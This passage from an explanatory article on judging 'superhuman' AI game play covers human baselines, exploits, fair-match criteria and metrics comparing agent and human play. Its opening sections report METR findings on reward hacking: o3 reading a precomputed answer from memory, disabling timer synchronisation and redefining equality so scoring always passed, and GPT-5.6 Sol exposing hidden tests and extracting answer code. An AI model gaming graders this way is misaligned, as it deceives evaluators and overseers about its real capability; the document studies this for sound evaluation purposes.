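This is the HNS formula with the starting solution in place of random play and the reference solution in place of the human tester. On a task scored directly in seconds, if the starting code takes 200 seconds, the reference solution 100 and the agent's code 75, the agent scores 1.25. A score above 1 means the agent beat the reference solution, which is not the same as beating a typical expert who attempts the task.

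In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer to check the result against. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the calculation to finish, so it appeared to solve the problem almost instantly. In another case, o3 redefined "equals" so that the scorer's comparison of its answer with the correct one always returned true.

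METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed the scorer in about 30% of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one task, compared with 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea.

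o3 could apparently identify what its users wanted, whereas the agent in CoastRunners had no information that its designers wanted the boat to finish the race. After o3 planned the first hack described above, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. People working on METR's tasks could earn more money with a higher score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

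METR found the RE-Bench cases by inspecting unusually high scores. That does not work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so there METR had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to check. On a set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cases. The transcript reader also found two that score inspection had missed, and it missed one that score inspection had found. A limit on scores, like the cap in ARC-AGI-3, reduces an exploit's effect on the average, but it can also hide the impossibly high score that would have revealed the exploit, unless researchers check the raw results.

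### Three ways to count a cheating run

In 2025 METR excluded successful hacks from its reported results but warned that it might have missed some. By June 2026 its standard practice was to mark cheating runs as failures. The choice matters most for METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

How cheating runs are counted can change a model's score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 67% if they are excluded.

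METR (2026) encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model exposed the hidden tests using code it had concealed in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
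|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

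METR had tried to reduce the problem in January 2026, when it removed 15 tasks from its set and revised 53, in some cases because the tasks were easy to game. It also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

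## When a non-human strategy undermines a superhuman claim

So far "superhuman" has meant only that an agent scored above a chosen human baseline, but people who read the word in a headline usually think it means more.

### Four claims that "superhuman" can carry

| What the speaker may be claiming | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The agent scored higher than people under the stated rules | A broken rule, a scoring error, or people who score higher under the same rules |
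| The agent does the intended task better than people | Play that leaves out the skills the designers had in mind |
| The agent has a skill that survives changes to the task | A collapse after a change that people cope with easily |
| The agent understands the task as people do | Mistakes that nobody with that understanding would make, and that persist when the agent gets a fair chance to avoid them |

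The Q\*bert agent that found the million-point bug beat the human tester's score, and the benchmark's rules don't forbid using bugs, so the claim that its score is superhuman is true. But it is true only of the agent's average score, since the agent did badly in most episodes, and it would be false if the baseline were the world record.

Whether the nudging agent did the intended task in Video Pinball depends on how that task is defined. Atari says the game requires skillful control of the flippers, which the agent never used. But Atari also gives the goal as keeping the ball in play and scoring as many points as possible, and the game awards an extra ball for hitting a certain target four times, apparently the same target the agent hit exactly four times. The agent was very good at the stated goal, though it showed none of the flipper skill Atari describes.

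DQN's Pong score collapsed when the opponent stood still between shots, a change that wouldn't trouble a player who watches the ball. This refutes the claim that DQN had learned a lasting skill, at least for this change. No player keeps a skill under every possible change, so anyone who claims a lasting skill should say which changes the claim covers. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note that people might expect a champion Go program to manage on a board of a different size, or to lose on purpose, but that most systems of the time could not do such things.

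Even a change of opponent can undermine a superhuman claim. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its public Dota 2 games, but Canaan and colleagues mention that one human team beat it ten times in a row. Those ten games make up nearly a quarter of its losses, and such a streak is very unlikely to be luck.

KataGo's losses to the ring attack suggest that it doesn't understand Go the way humans do, because a person who knows how capturing works can see the danger. The losses don't prove this, though, since a player can make a mistake despite having the relevant knowledge.

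### Playing within the rules

One position is that any play the rules allow is legitimate. On this view, if the designers of Video Pinball wanted players to use the flippers, they should have penalized nudging more heavily. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the nudging "a rational choice" from a pure scoring perspective, though they add that people would consider it cheating. Canaan and colleagues cite a commentator who made a practical version of the argument. He or she welcomed AlphaStar's very precise control of many units because the research was supposed to help with real-world problems, where an agent should use whatever advantages it has.

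The practical argument works only for advantages that are useful outside the game. Fast, precise control would be useful in many jobs, but exploiting a bug in Q\*bert helps only in that game.

The opposing position is that the score is meant to measure an ability, so play that bypasses the ability makes the score uninformative. Psychologists call this a matter of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the construct its users want to know about. A construct is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or skill at pinball, so the score is only evidence of it. Language-model tests have the same difficulty. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences and concluded that very few evaluate capabilities rigorously.

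Bayes' rule shows how much a loophole weakens the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{skill} \mid \text{high score})}{P(\text{no skill} \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{no skill})} \times \frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{no skill})}$$

Suppose that 90% of skilled agents get a high score and only 1% of unskilled ones do. A high score then multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled by 90. If a simple trick raises the share of unskilled agents with high scores to 45%, a high score only doubles those odds. This applies to every high-scoring agent, including those that never used the trick, until somebody checks how they played.

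Much of the disagreement goes away once people say what they are using the score to measure. Exploiting the Q\*bert bug is a valid success if the score is meant to measure the ability to collect reward, but it is no evidence of skill at hopping around the pyramid and avoiding enemies.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). For example, native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim".

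Poor performance can mean that an ability is missing or that something else is hiding it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. They expected the object to fall, but their poor motor control had hidden this. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which confirmed that he lacked some ability that language requires.

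Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Put human limits on the machine. He suspects that some strange-looking play in video games comes from a constant view of the whole map, fast calculation and superhuman reactions, and might look more human without them.
- Put the machine's limits on people. Image classifiers label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from a fixed list of labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
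- Give each a version of the task that suits it, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

Two agents from earlier sections resemble the babies and the chimpanzee. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a setup that did not preserve its reasoning between moves, so it would have been wrong to conclude that Astra could not work out the games. KataGo's obstacle was removed too, by letting it search much more, but it still lost most of its games to the ring attack, and extra training on the attack did not fix the weakness. KataGo evidently doesn't understand capturing the way people do, but it is far stronger than people in ordinary games, so the claim about its results still holds.

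The distinction between performance and competence also applies to high scores. When o3 redefined "equals" in the scoring code, it performed well without competence, like a student who cheats on an exam. A machine can also score higher because it lacks a limit that people have. When AlphaStar won its first matches, for example, it could view all visible units at once.

### What a fair match would require

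Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a match between a person and a machine can be unfair. The examples below for knowledge and psychology come from the 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The others come from cases described earlier.

| Dimension | Do both sides have the same... | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | information about the game? | AlphaStar's first version read a list of units, while people had to move a camera |
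| Output | actions, speed and precision? | The 2020 Gran Turismo agent reacted in about 4 milliseconds and people in about 200 |
| Experience | amount of practice? | DQN practiced each Atari game for 38 days and the tester for two hours |
| Knowledge | reference material? | Deep Blue used a database of openings and endgames |
| Compute | computing power? | KataGo can examine millions of positions before a move |
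| Psychology | exposure to fear and fatigue? | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
| Common sense | knowledge of the wider world? | People recognize that an aircraft in River Raid needs fuel |

Most of these examples favor the machine, though common sense usually favors the person. In contests between people, officials mostly regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs. Spectators treat other differences as part of a player's skill. They admire a person who has studied more, calculates further ahead or stays calm, but may call a machine with the same advantages unfair.

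Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match is possible only against a machine that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human who has lived a human life. They don't think this makes game results meaningless. They ask whether a match preserves the "essence of the game", a phrase they take from the organizers of robot soccer. Soccer robots shouldn't run much faster than people, because few spectators would then agree that the robots had won at soccer. But making a Go program move the stones with a robotic arm wouldn't make the match fairer, because handling the stones has nothing to do with being good at Go.

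Fairness therefore depends on particular advantages, which researchers can often test. GT Sophy still set superhuman lap times after its developers retrained it with slower reactions, which countered the suspicion that it won on reflexes. Researchers can't do the same for fear or fatigue, and making a program simulate them would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

### Is it a bias to want human-like play?

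Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one. They write about language models, but the argument also applies to games. In their example, a model that has learned a general method for addition is competent even if no person adds numbers that way, while a model that has memorized a huge table of sums is not, because it can't handle a sum outside the table.

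An early case is TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. In the early 1990s, it came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games. For certain opening rolls, it preferred a different move from the one experts favored. Later computer analysis supported the program's choice, which Canaan and colleagues report is now standard. It would have been wrong to mark the program down for not playing like an expert, just as the experts who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 were wrong.

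People are also inconsistent judges of what counts as human-like. Canaan and colleagues describe a magazine article on the Deep Blue match that dismissed the machine's play in one game as brute force, then found brilliance and humanity in the same machine's win in another.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, treating every failure as a lack of competence. In one experiment on complex grammar, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may also excuse human errors as slips while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined machine scores closely but have rarely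 been as skeptical about how researchers choose and score the human comparison. The Atari tester's two hours of practice are an example, although in that case the weak comparison favors the machine.

The objection succeeds against anyone who wants human-like play for its own sake. It doesn't justify the strategies of agents that depend on bugs and wrong cues, because Millière and Rathkopf still require a strategy to be robust and general. The Pong agent that copies its opponent fails that requirement, and the Brute, which replays stored button presses, closely resembles their table of sums.

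It is harder to decide whether a changed task still tests the same skill. Language models can solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which those models did badly without tools. One could make a similar argument about the Atari agents that failed at Boxing after the colors changed.

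Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't by itself settle whether a non-human strategy undermines a superhuman claim, because someone still has to decide which kinds of help are fair. In Go, ideal conditions can't include unlimited search, because a program with unlimited search would play perfectly without having learned anything.

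### How people keep records of their own play

Human players have argued about exploits for decades and have mostly responded by writing more detailed rules. Old School Gamer Magazine explained in January 2024 that the record-keeping organization Twin Galaxies has three main rules in its default category for Nintendo games: no glitches, no continues and no leeching. Leeching means collecting extra points through actions that don't help the player reach the next stage, when the player is free to move on. In the fighting game *P.O.W.*, for example, a player could go through the same doorway forever and beat the same two enemies each time. The magazine objects that such a player skips most of the game and that the record becomes a test of endurance.

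By this definition, the Kangaroo agents that never tried to leave the first level were leeching. The rule works less well in other games. Firing from the corner in Centipede still clears the centipedes, so the rule would probably allow it, and Video Pinball has no next stage to reach. The magazine calls the leeching rule the most ambiguous and subjective one in the scoring world.

Some rules apply to a single trick. In the arcade shooter Galaga, Twin Galaxies' *Track Rules* ban a way of making the enemies stop firing. But they let a solo player use the second player's side, where the score display has room for a millions digit. This is a simple remedy for the kind of score rollover that confused the Asterix results.

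Record-keepers don't all agree on which strategies to allow. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* allows leeching but bans glitches and scoring anomalies, so it would presumably reject the Q\*bert score and accept the Kangaroo one. It lists two records for Infiltrate. One player scored 2,043,600 points, largely by sitting in the lower left corner and firing constantly. The best score without this method is 100,250. That player used much the same strategy as the evolved Centipede program, so a degenerate strategy isn't necessarily non-human.

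Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, routinely keep separate records for runs with and without glitches. In November 2026, the Super Mario Bros. record was 4 minutes 54.299 seconds in the "any%" category, which allows glitches, and 5 minutes 2.685 seconds in the "glitchless" category. Both records are legitimate, and glitches save a top player about eight seconds. In Infiltrate, the corner accounts for about 95% of the higher score. An AI benchmark could publish a similar pair of scores so that readers know how much of the result depends on the exploit.

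The boundaries between categories still require judgment. TASVideos, a site for runs that people build with software tools, has a category without "major skips", which it generally defines as unintended skips of otherwise unavoidable gameplay, though the details vary by game. For Mario Kart, *"No Skip" Category Rules* lists the rules for each track. On one track, players may take a shortcut across a canyon and brush the wall, but they may not ride along it. People can write rules this specific only for tricks they already know, and a trained agent may find one that isn't on any list, as the Q\*bert agent did.

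Speedrunners also keep tool-assisted runs separate from those that people play live. The fastest tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. presses left and right at the same time, which a normal controller doesn't allow. Moderators also want to see how a player got a very fast time. According to *Category Rearrangement*, a notice on the game's leaderboard, players who submit an any% run under 4 minutes 57 seconds must include the full session, and runs on an emulator must also show the player's button presses.

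## Metrics that compare how agents and people play

Speedrun moderators ask for recordings because a finishing time doesn't show how the player achieved it. AI researchers can save every screen, action and reward of an agent's play, but they mostly compare agents by performance, which *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) describes as the de facto method. They can use these records to calculate behavioral metrics, which measure how an agent plays instead of its final score. To compare the agent with people, they also need equally detailed records of several people playing the same version of the game.

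### Where the points come from

The easiest comparison sorts a player's points by source. It requires a log of every reward and the event behind it, such as finishing a level, killing an enemy or collecting a bonus. Dividing the points from each kind of event by the total gives a set of shares that add up to 1. Suppose that a group of people and two agents have these shares:

| | Levels | Enemies | Bonuses |
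|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Agent A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The two agents can have the same human-normalized score (HNS), because the share of points from bonuses doesn't depend on the total. If each agent scores 10,000 points, A gets 1,000 from bonuses and B gets 9,500, probably because B has found a loop.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence turns such a difference into one number. If P and Q are two players' shares and M is the average of the two, then

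$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 bits when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the players have no source of points in common. If a coin flip chooses one of the players and one of that player's points is then picked at random, the divergence is the average amount of information that the point's source gives about which player scored it. In the example, A's divergence from the people is about 0.002 bits and B's is about 0.63 bits.

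Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, used similar numbers for a different purpose, training agents to play in a style chosen by a game designer. They describe a style as a behavior vector, a list of values between 0 and 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and mobility. Some values are ratios, such as the composition of the score, and others accumulate during a game, such as the total score. Ratios are more useful for comparing agents with people, because a stronger player doesn't automatically get a different value. Other traits depend on the genre, such as weapon preference in a shooter or pass accuracy in a sports game.

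Point shares should easily reveal an agent that repeats the first level of Kangaroo, but researchers have to choose how to average them. The Q\*bert agent that found the million-point bug earned about 99% of its points in eight of its 30 episodes, presumably from the bug. If researchers calculated the shares for each episode and then averaged them, the bug's share would be only about 27%. The 99% figure shows how much of the HNS depends on the bug, and the 27% figure shows how often the agent triggers it.

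The method also depends on the list of events. Points from an unknown bug will go into the wrong category unless the log has a category for unexplained rewards. Pong has only one way to score, so every player has the same shares, including an agent that copies its opponent's paddle. The shares also don't show how a player caused an event. In Centipede, someone who dodges and aims might hit a similar mix of targets to someone who sits in the corner and fires.

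### How far apart people are

Whether a divergence of 0.002 bits is small depends on how much people differ from one another. Suppose the group in the example has two people, one with shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the other with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

| Comparison | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.037 |
| Agent A with each person, averaged | 0.012 |
| Agent B with each person, averaged | 0.63 |

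Agent A is closer to the two people than they are to each other, so this metric gives no sign that it is non-human. Agent B is 17 times as far from them as they are from each other.

The same yardstick works for any measure of distance d. With n people h₁ to hₙ and an agent a, researchers calculate

$$D_{\text{human–human}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(h_i, h_j) \qquad D_{\text{agent–human}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(a, h_i)$$

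and compare the two results. Without the human–human figure, they might call an agent non-human for differing from one person as much as any other person would.

Comparing the agent with individuals rather than their average is important. Agent A's divergence from the average of the two people was only 0.002 bits, because an average lies between the people it summarizes and is easier to be close to. An average can also match no actual player, for instance if half the players chase bonuses and the other half ignore them.

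The usual Atari baseline comes from a single professional tester, so it can't supply a distance between human players. That distance also depends on which players are chosen. In Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues selected the top one, three and five players in each game by their highest score. Players selected this way may play more alike than people in general, which would make an agent look stranger by comparison.

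### Places and actions

Two players can earn points from the same events and still spend their time in different parts of a game. If S_A and S_B are the sets of game states that players A and B visited, the overlap between them is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two players as the number of states both visited divided by the number at least one visited. An agent that never leaves the first level has a low overlap with people who reach the fifth, whatever its score.

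*Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) found the index useful in games with many possible states and little randomness. With more randomness, two people with the same style may reach different states by chance. In a small game, every player may visit every state, so the index is 1 for everybody. The index also gives the same weight to a state a player passed through once and one where the player spent an hour.

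The index ignores what players do in the states they share. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, compared exactly that. Their playstyle distance needs only recorded screens and the action taken at each one:

1. Convert every screen into one of a limited number of states.
2. Find the states that appear in both players' recordings, leaving out those that either player visited very rarely.
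3. In each shared state, measure how much the two players' actions differ.
4. Average the differences, giving more weight to states that the players visited often.

The first step is necessary because two recordings of a racing game may not contain a single identical screen. Even if each screen is shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels with 16 levels of brightness, there are 16^64 possible images. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress screens into about a million codes. Other parts of the network had to reconstruct the screen and predict the player's action from these codes.

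For the third step they used the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂, which measures how much effort it would take to turn one distribution of actions into the other. With π_A(s) as the distribution of A's actions in state s, the whole calculation is

$$d(A, B) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim A}\left[W_2(\pi_A(s), \pi_B(s))\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[W_2(\pi_A(s), \pi_B(s))\right]$$

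where the averages cover shared states only, weighted by A's visits in the first term and B's in the second. If the players share no states, the distance is undefined.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the distance metric could match a new recording to the player who made it. In one racing game, six people each used a speed boost in their own way, and the metric identified the right person 93% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. In seven Atari games, it identified which of 20 trained agents was playing with 80% to 99% accuracy, although some of the agents differed only in the random seed used in training. Because the metric can detect such small differences in habit, a measurable distance between an agent and a person is weak evidence that they use different kinds of strategy.

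The distance also has a blind spot where overlap does well. An agent might play the start of a level as people do and then spend an hour in a loop that no person ever enters. Only the shared states count, so the agent looks human. In 2024 Lin and colleagues combined the two ideas in a measure called playstyle similarity:

$$\text{PS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|S_A \cup S_B|}\sum_{s \in S_A \cap S_B} e^{-d(s)}$$

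Here d(s) is the difference between the players' actions in state s, rescaled so that the average difference is 1. Each shared state adds 1 if the players act identically there and less if they don't, while unshared states add nothing. Suppose two players visit 100 states between them, and both visit 40 of those. If they act identically in all 40, their similarity is 0.40. If their actions differ by the average amount in each of the 40, it falls to about 0.15.

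These similarity values are hard to interpret by themselves. In a racing game, two samples from the same computer driver had a similarity of only 0.075 on this scale of 0 to 1. A version of that driver with a target speed of 80 instead of 60 had a similarity of 0.047 to the original. Researchers should therefore report the similarity between different sessions by the same person, as well as the similarity between different people.

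Lin sorts measures of playstyle into four families: features defined by experts, models that learn styles from data, direct comparisons of policies, and methods based on discrete states like the ones above. Features defined by hand, such as the shares of points, are easy to interpret but must be redesigned for each game. Discrete states need no labels or expert knowledge, but the result depends on how well the compression works. A network might give two Pong screens the same code if they differ only in the ball's position, since the ball covers so few pixels. Requiring the code to predict the player's action should reduce this risk. The tests that Lin and colleagues ran in 2021 show only that the metric can tell players apart, and they left judging whether an AI acts like a human to future work.

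### Matching human moves

Chess is good for comparing single decisions because people have played billions of games online, and the sites record every move and the players' ratings. Researchers show a program positions from human games. Its move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which it picks the move the person played.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, prepared nine test sets of about 500,000 chess positions each, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900. They left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They tested two strong programs, Stockfish and Leela, at many strength levels, along with their own program, Maia. Maia uses a network like Leela's but learned from human games to predict the next human move.

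| Program | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 33–41% |
| Leela, strongest version | up to 46% |
| Maia | 46–53% |

How accuracy changes with the human players' rating is more informative than the averages. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead makes it weaker, but every version still matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost all levels. A weakened engine can thus win as often as a person does while choosing quite different moves. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

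Stockfish's 41% is better than it looks, because no program gets close to 100%. A program must choose one move for each position, and players of different strengths choose different ones. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the latest version of Maia, predicts 57.1% of moves on a standard test set, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models.

Part of the remaining gap comes from information that isn't on the board. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) also uses the players' clocks. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were critically short of time, a situation left out of Maia-3's training. Another part comes from differences between individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 points by tuning a model to one player, but they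 needed at least 5,000 of that player's games. Measuring how often humans match each other's moves would require different people of similar strength to face the same position.

Move-matching can also exaggerate how alike two players are. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela matched people more often when one move was much better than the rest, for example when a player could recapture a piece. Matching on such moves is weak evidence of a shared strategy, so it is better to report results separately for positions with several good moves.

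The metric is a weak measure of personal style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on particular players' games raised a model's average accuracy by only 0.5%, which the paper treats as a limitation of the metric. Two agents can also match the same 45% of human moves and choose different moves from each other in the other 55% of cases.

### Agreement with a solver

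In some games, a program called a solver can work out how good every legal move is, so researchers can compare people's and agents' moves with the best one. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) does this for Four in a Row, in which players drop pieces into seven columns. Its simplest metric is the share of a player's moves that match the solver's best column.

They also counted how often players avoid a tempting mistake. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible on each move, although this can leave them with few good moves later. Let V(s, a) be the value of action a in state s according to the solver or a search program, and let g be the greedy action, here the one that flips the most discs. A state is a trap if the best action is better than g by at least a set margin. Then

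$$\text{greedy trap avoidance} = \frac{\text{trap states where } V(s, a) > V(s, g)}{\text{all trap states}}$$

where a is the action the player chose. A player who faces 20 traps and finds something better than the greedy move in 15 of them scores 75%. The metric doesn't show how much better those moves were, so Guo and colleagues also calculated the average advantage of the chosen move over the greedy one.

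These metrics compare how people and language-model agents change with practice. In Four in a Row, all 12 people agreed with the solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. In Othello on a small board, 10 of 11 people got better at the positions where the choice mattered most. Four kinds of agents that take notes on their own games played 128 games of each type. They improved at times, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared. The agents could state sensible principles, such as checking for threats, and then fail to apply them.

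Guo and colleagues recruited only 32 people for three games, and they mention that some may have been distracted. They also chose games with an obvious greedy mistake, so the contrast may be weaker in other games.

Agreement with a solver measures how well a player plays, not how closely they play like a human. Two players who each find the best move 80% of the time may make their mistakes in entirely different positions. When several moves win, a player can also lose credit for choosing a different one from the solver, unless the researchers count all equally good moves as correct.

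### Shared mistakes

Error consistency measures whether two players make mistakes on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it for image recognition, but it works wherever both players face the same items and each answer is right or wrong. In a game, the items could be positions, and a solver could mark each move as right or wrong.

Raw agreement is misleading, because two accurate players agree most of the time by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, their expected agreement is

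$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two players who are each 90% accurate agree by chance 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Over 100 positions, each player makes ten mistakes, and they share two of them, compared with one expected by chance. If they shared all ten, κ would be 1.

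In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and image-recognition networks classified altered photographs that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain, κ was 0.711. The two networks tended to misclassify the same images as each other, but not the same ones as people. Geirhos and colleagues consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two players use the same strategy, since different methods can give the same answers.

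More recent vision studies show that agreement between people varies widely. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the average κ between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gave almost the same result, 0.487. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about pictures, the best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the human consensus. Each person's κ with the other participants was 0.63 in one viewing condition and 0.37 in another, so a model's κ means little without the human figure for the same condition.

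κ can make a superhuman agent look less human just because it plays better. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that κ can't be high when the two accuracies are very different. Suppose that a person finds the right move 70% of the time and an agent 95% of the time. Even if the agent errs only in positions where the person also errs, they are both right or both wrong 75% of the time, against 68% expected by chance, so κ is at most 0.22. If the agent never errs, κ is 0, or undefined if the person never errs either.

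Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right half the time. In their model, κ then equals the share of answers the agent copied from people, regardless of the agent's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret, but a very accurate agent's κ is still limited. If people are wrong half the time, an agent that is right 95% of the time can have copied at most 10% of its answers from them, so its κ can't exceed 0.1.

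It may be more useful to check directly whether the agent's few mistakes occur in positions that people find difficult. KataGo's losses to the ring attack would stand out because people don't find those positions difficult.

The estimates are also noisy. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. When they reanalyzed published results, the gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

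### Human raters and model judges

Researchers can also ask people whether an agent's play looks human, rather than calculating a metric from its moves. In the Navigation Turing Test, raters judge recordings of people and agents moving through a 3D video game. If raters see one human and one agent recording side by side and pick out the human only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. If they judge recordings one at a time, researchers need to compare how often agents and real people are labeled human. An agent that passes as human in 60% of recordings is doing well if people pass in only 65%.

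Raters can notice odd behavior that nobody thought to measure, such as the two Q\*bert exploits. But they would probably not flag a Pong agent that copies its opponent, because its movements look normal. They might also mark down a brilliant move because it is unfamiliar. Watching recordings is also slow.

A language model can read far more records than a person can. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, used one to detect behaviors such as deception and exploitation in text games played by AI models. A model first writes a rubric listing what counts as evidence of the behavior. A judge model then reads the record of an episode and decides whether the player attempted the behavior, carried it out and succeeded. Separate pieces of code check the game state, for example the rewards, for signs of the same behavior. If S is the judge's verdict and M is the result of the code, both 1 for yes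 and 0 for no, the final label is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = 1 \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gu and colleagues use the code to correct a judge who missed a behavior, but not to overrule one who reported a behavior that never happened. They chose this rule because the code's detections are very reliable, but it can't detect every form of a behavior.

The judge agreed with human reviewers about whether models had attempted covert coordination in 86.0% of cases from existing games and 88.9% of cases from newly written ones. Two people agreed with each other in 85.0% and 79.3% of cases, so the judge seems about as reliable as another person. But the figures for agreement between people rest on only 20 and 29 cases, and none of the percentages are corrected for chance. Models attempted covert coordination in about 13% of episodes, and at that rate two labelers whose decisions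 were unrelated would still agree about 77% of the time.

The rubric for cooperation required a "mutually beneficial outcome", which the judge sometimes mistook for winning the game. In Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties, it found 15 cases of completed cooperation but counted only two as successful, mostly because another player later assassinated the one who had cooperated. Reviewers also noticed that some models had misunderstood the rules, so they appeared to show behavior they hadn't intended or missed chances they hadn't recognized.

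Gu and colleagues applied their method only to AI models, in games designed to encourage the behaviors, so their rates don't measure how often the behaviors occur in ordinary play. To compare agents with people, researchers would give a judge the same rubric and records of both playing, without saying which is which.

### How different superhuman play should be

An agent that always chose a given person's move would be exactly as strong as that person, so a superhuman agent in a game like chess can't match people's moves perfectly. In a game of physical control, an agent can outperform a person while moving in much the same way. At Fuji, the simulated racing agent followed the professional's path closely and beat him by almost two seconds a lap.

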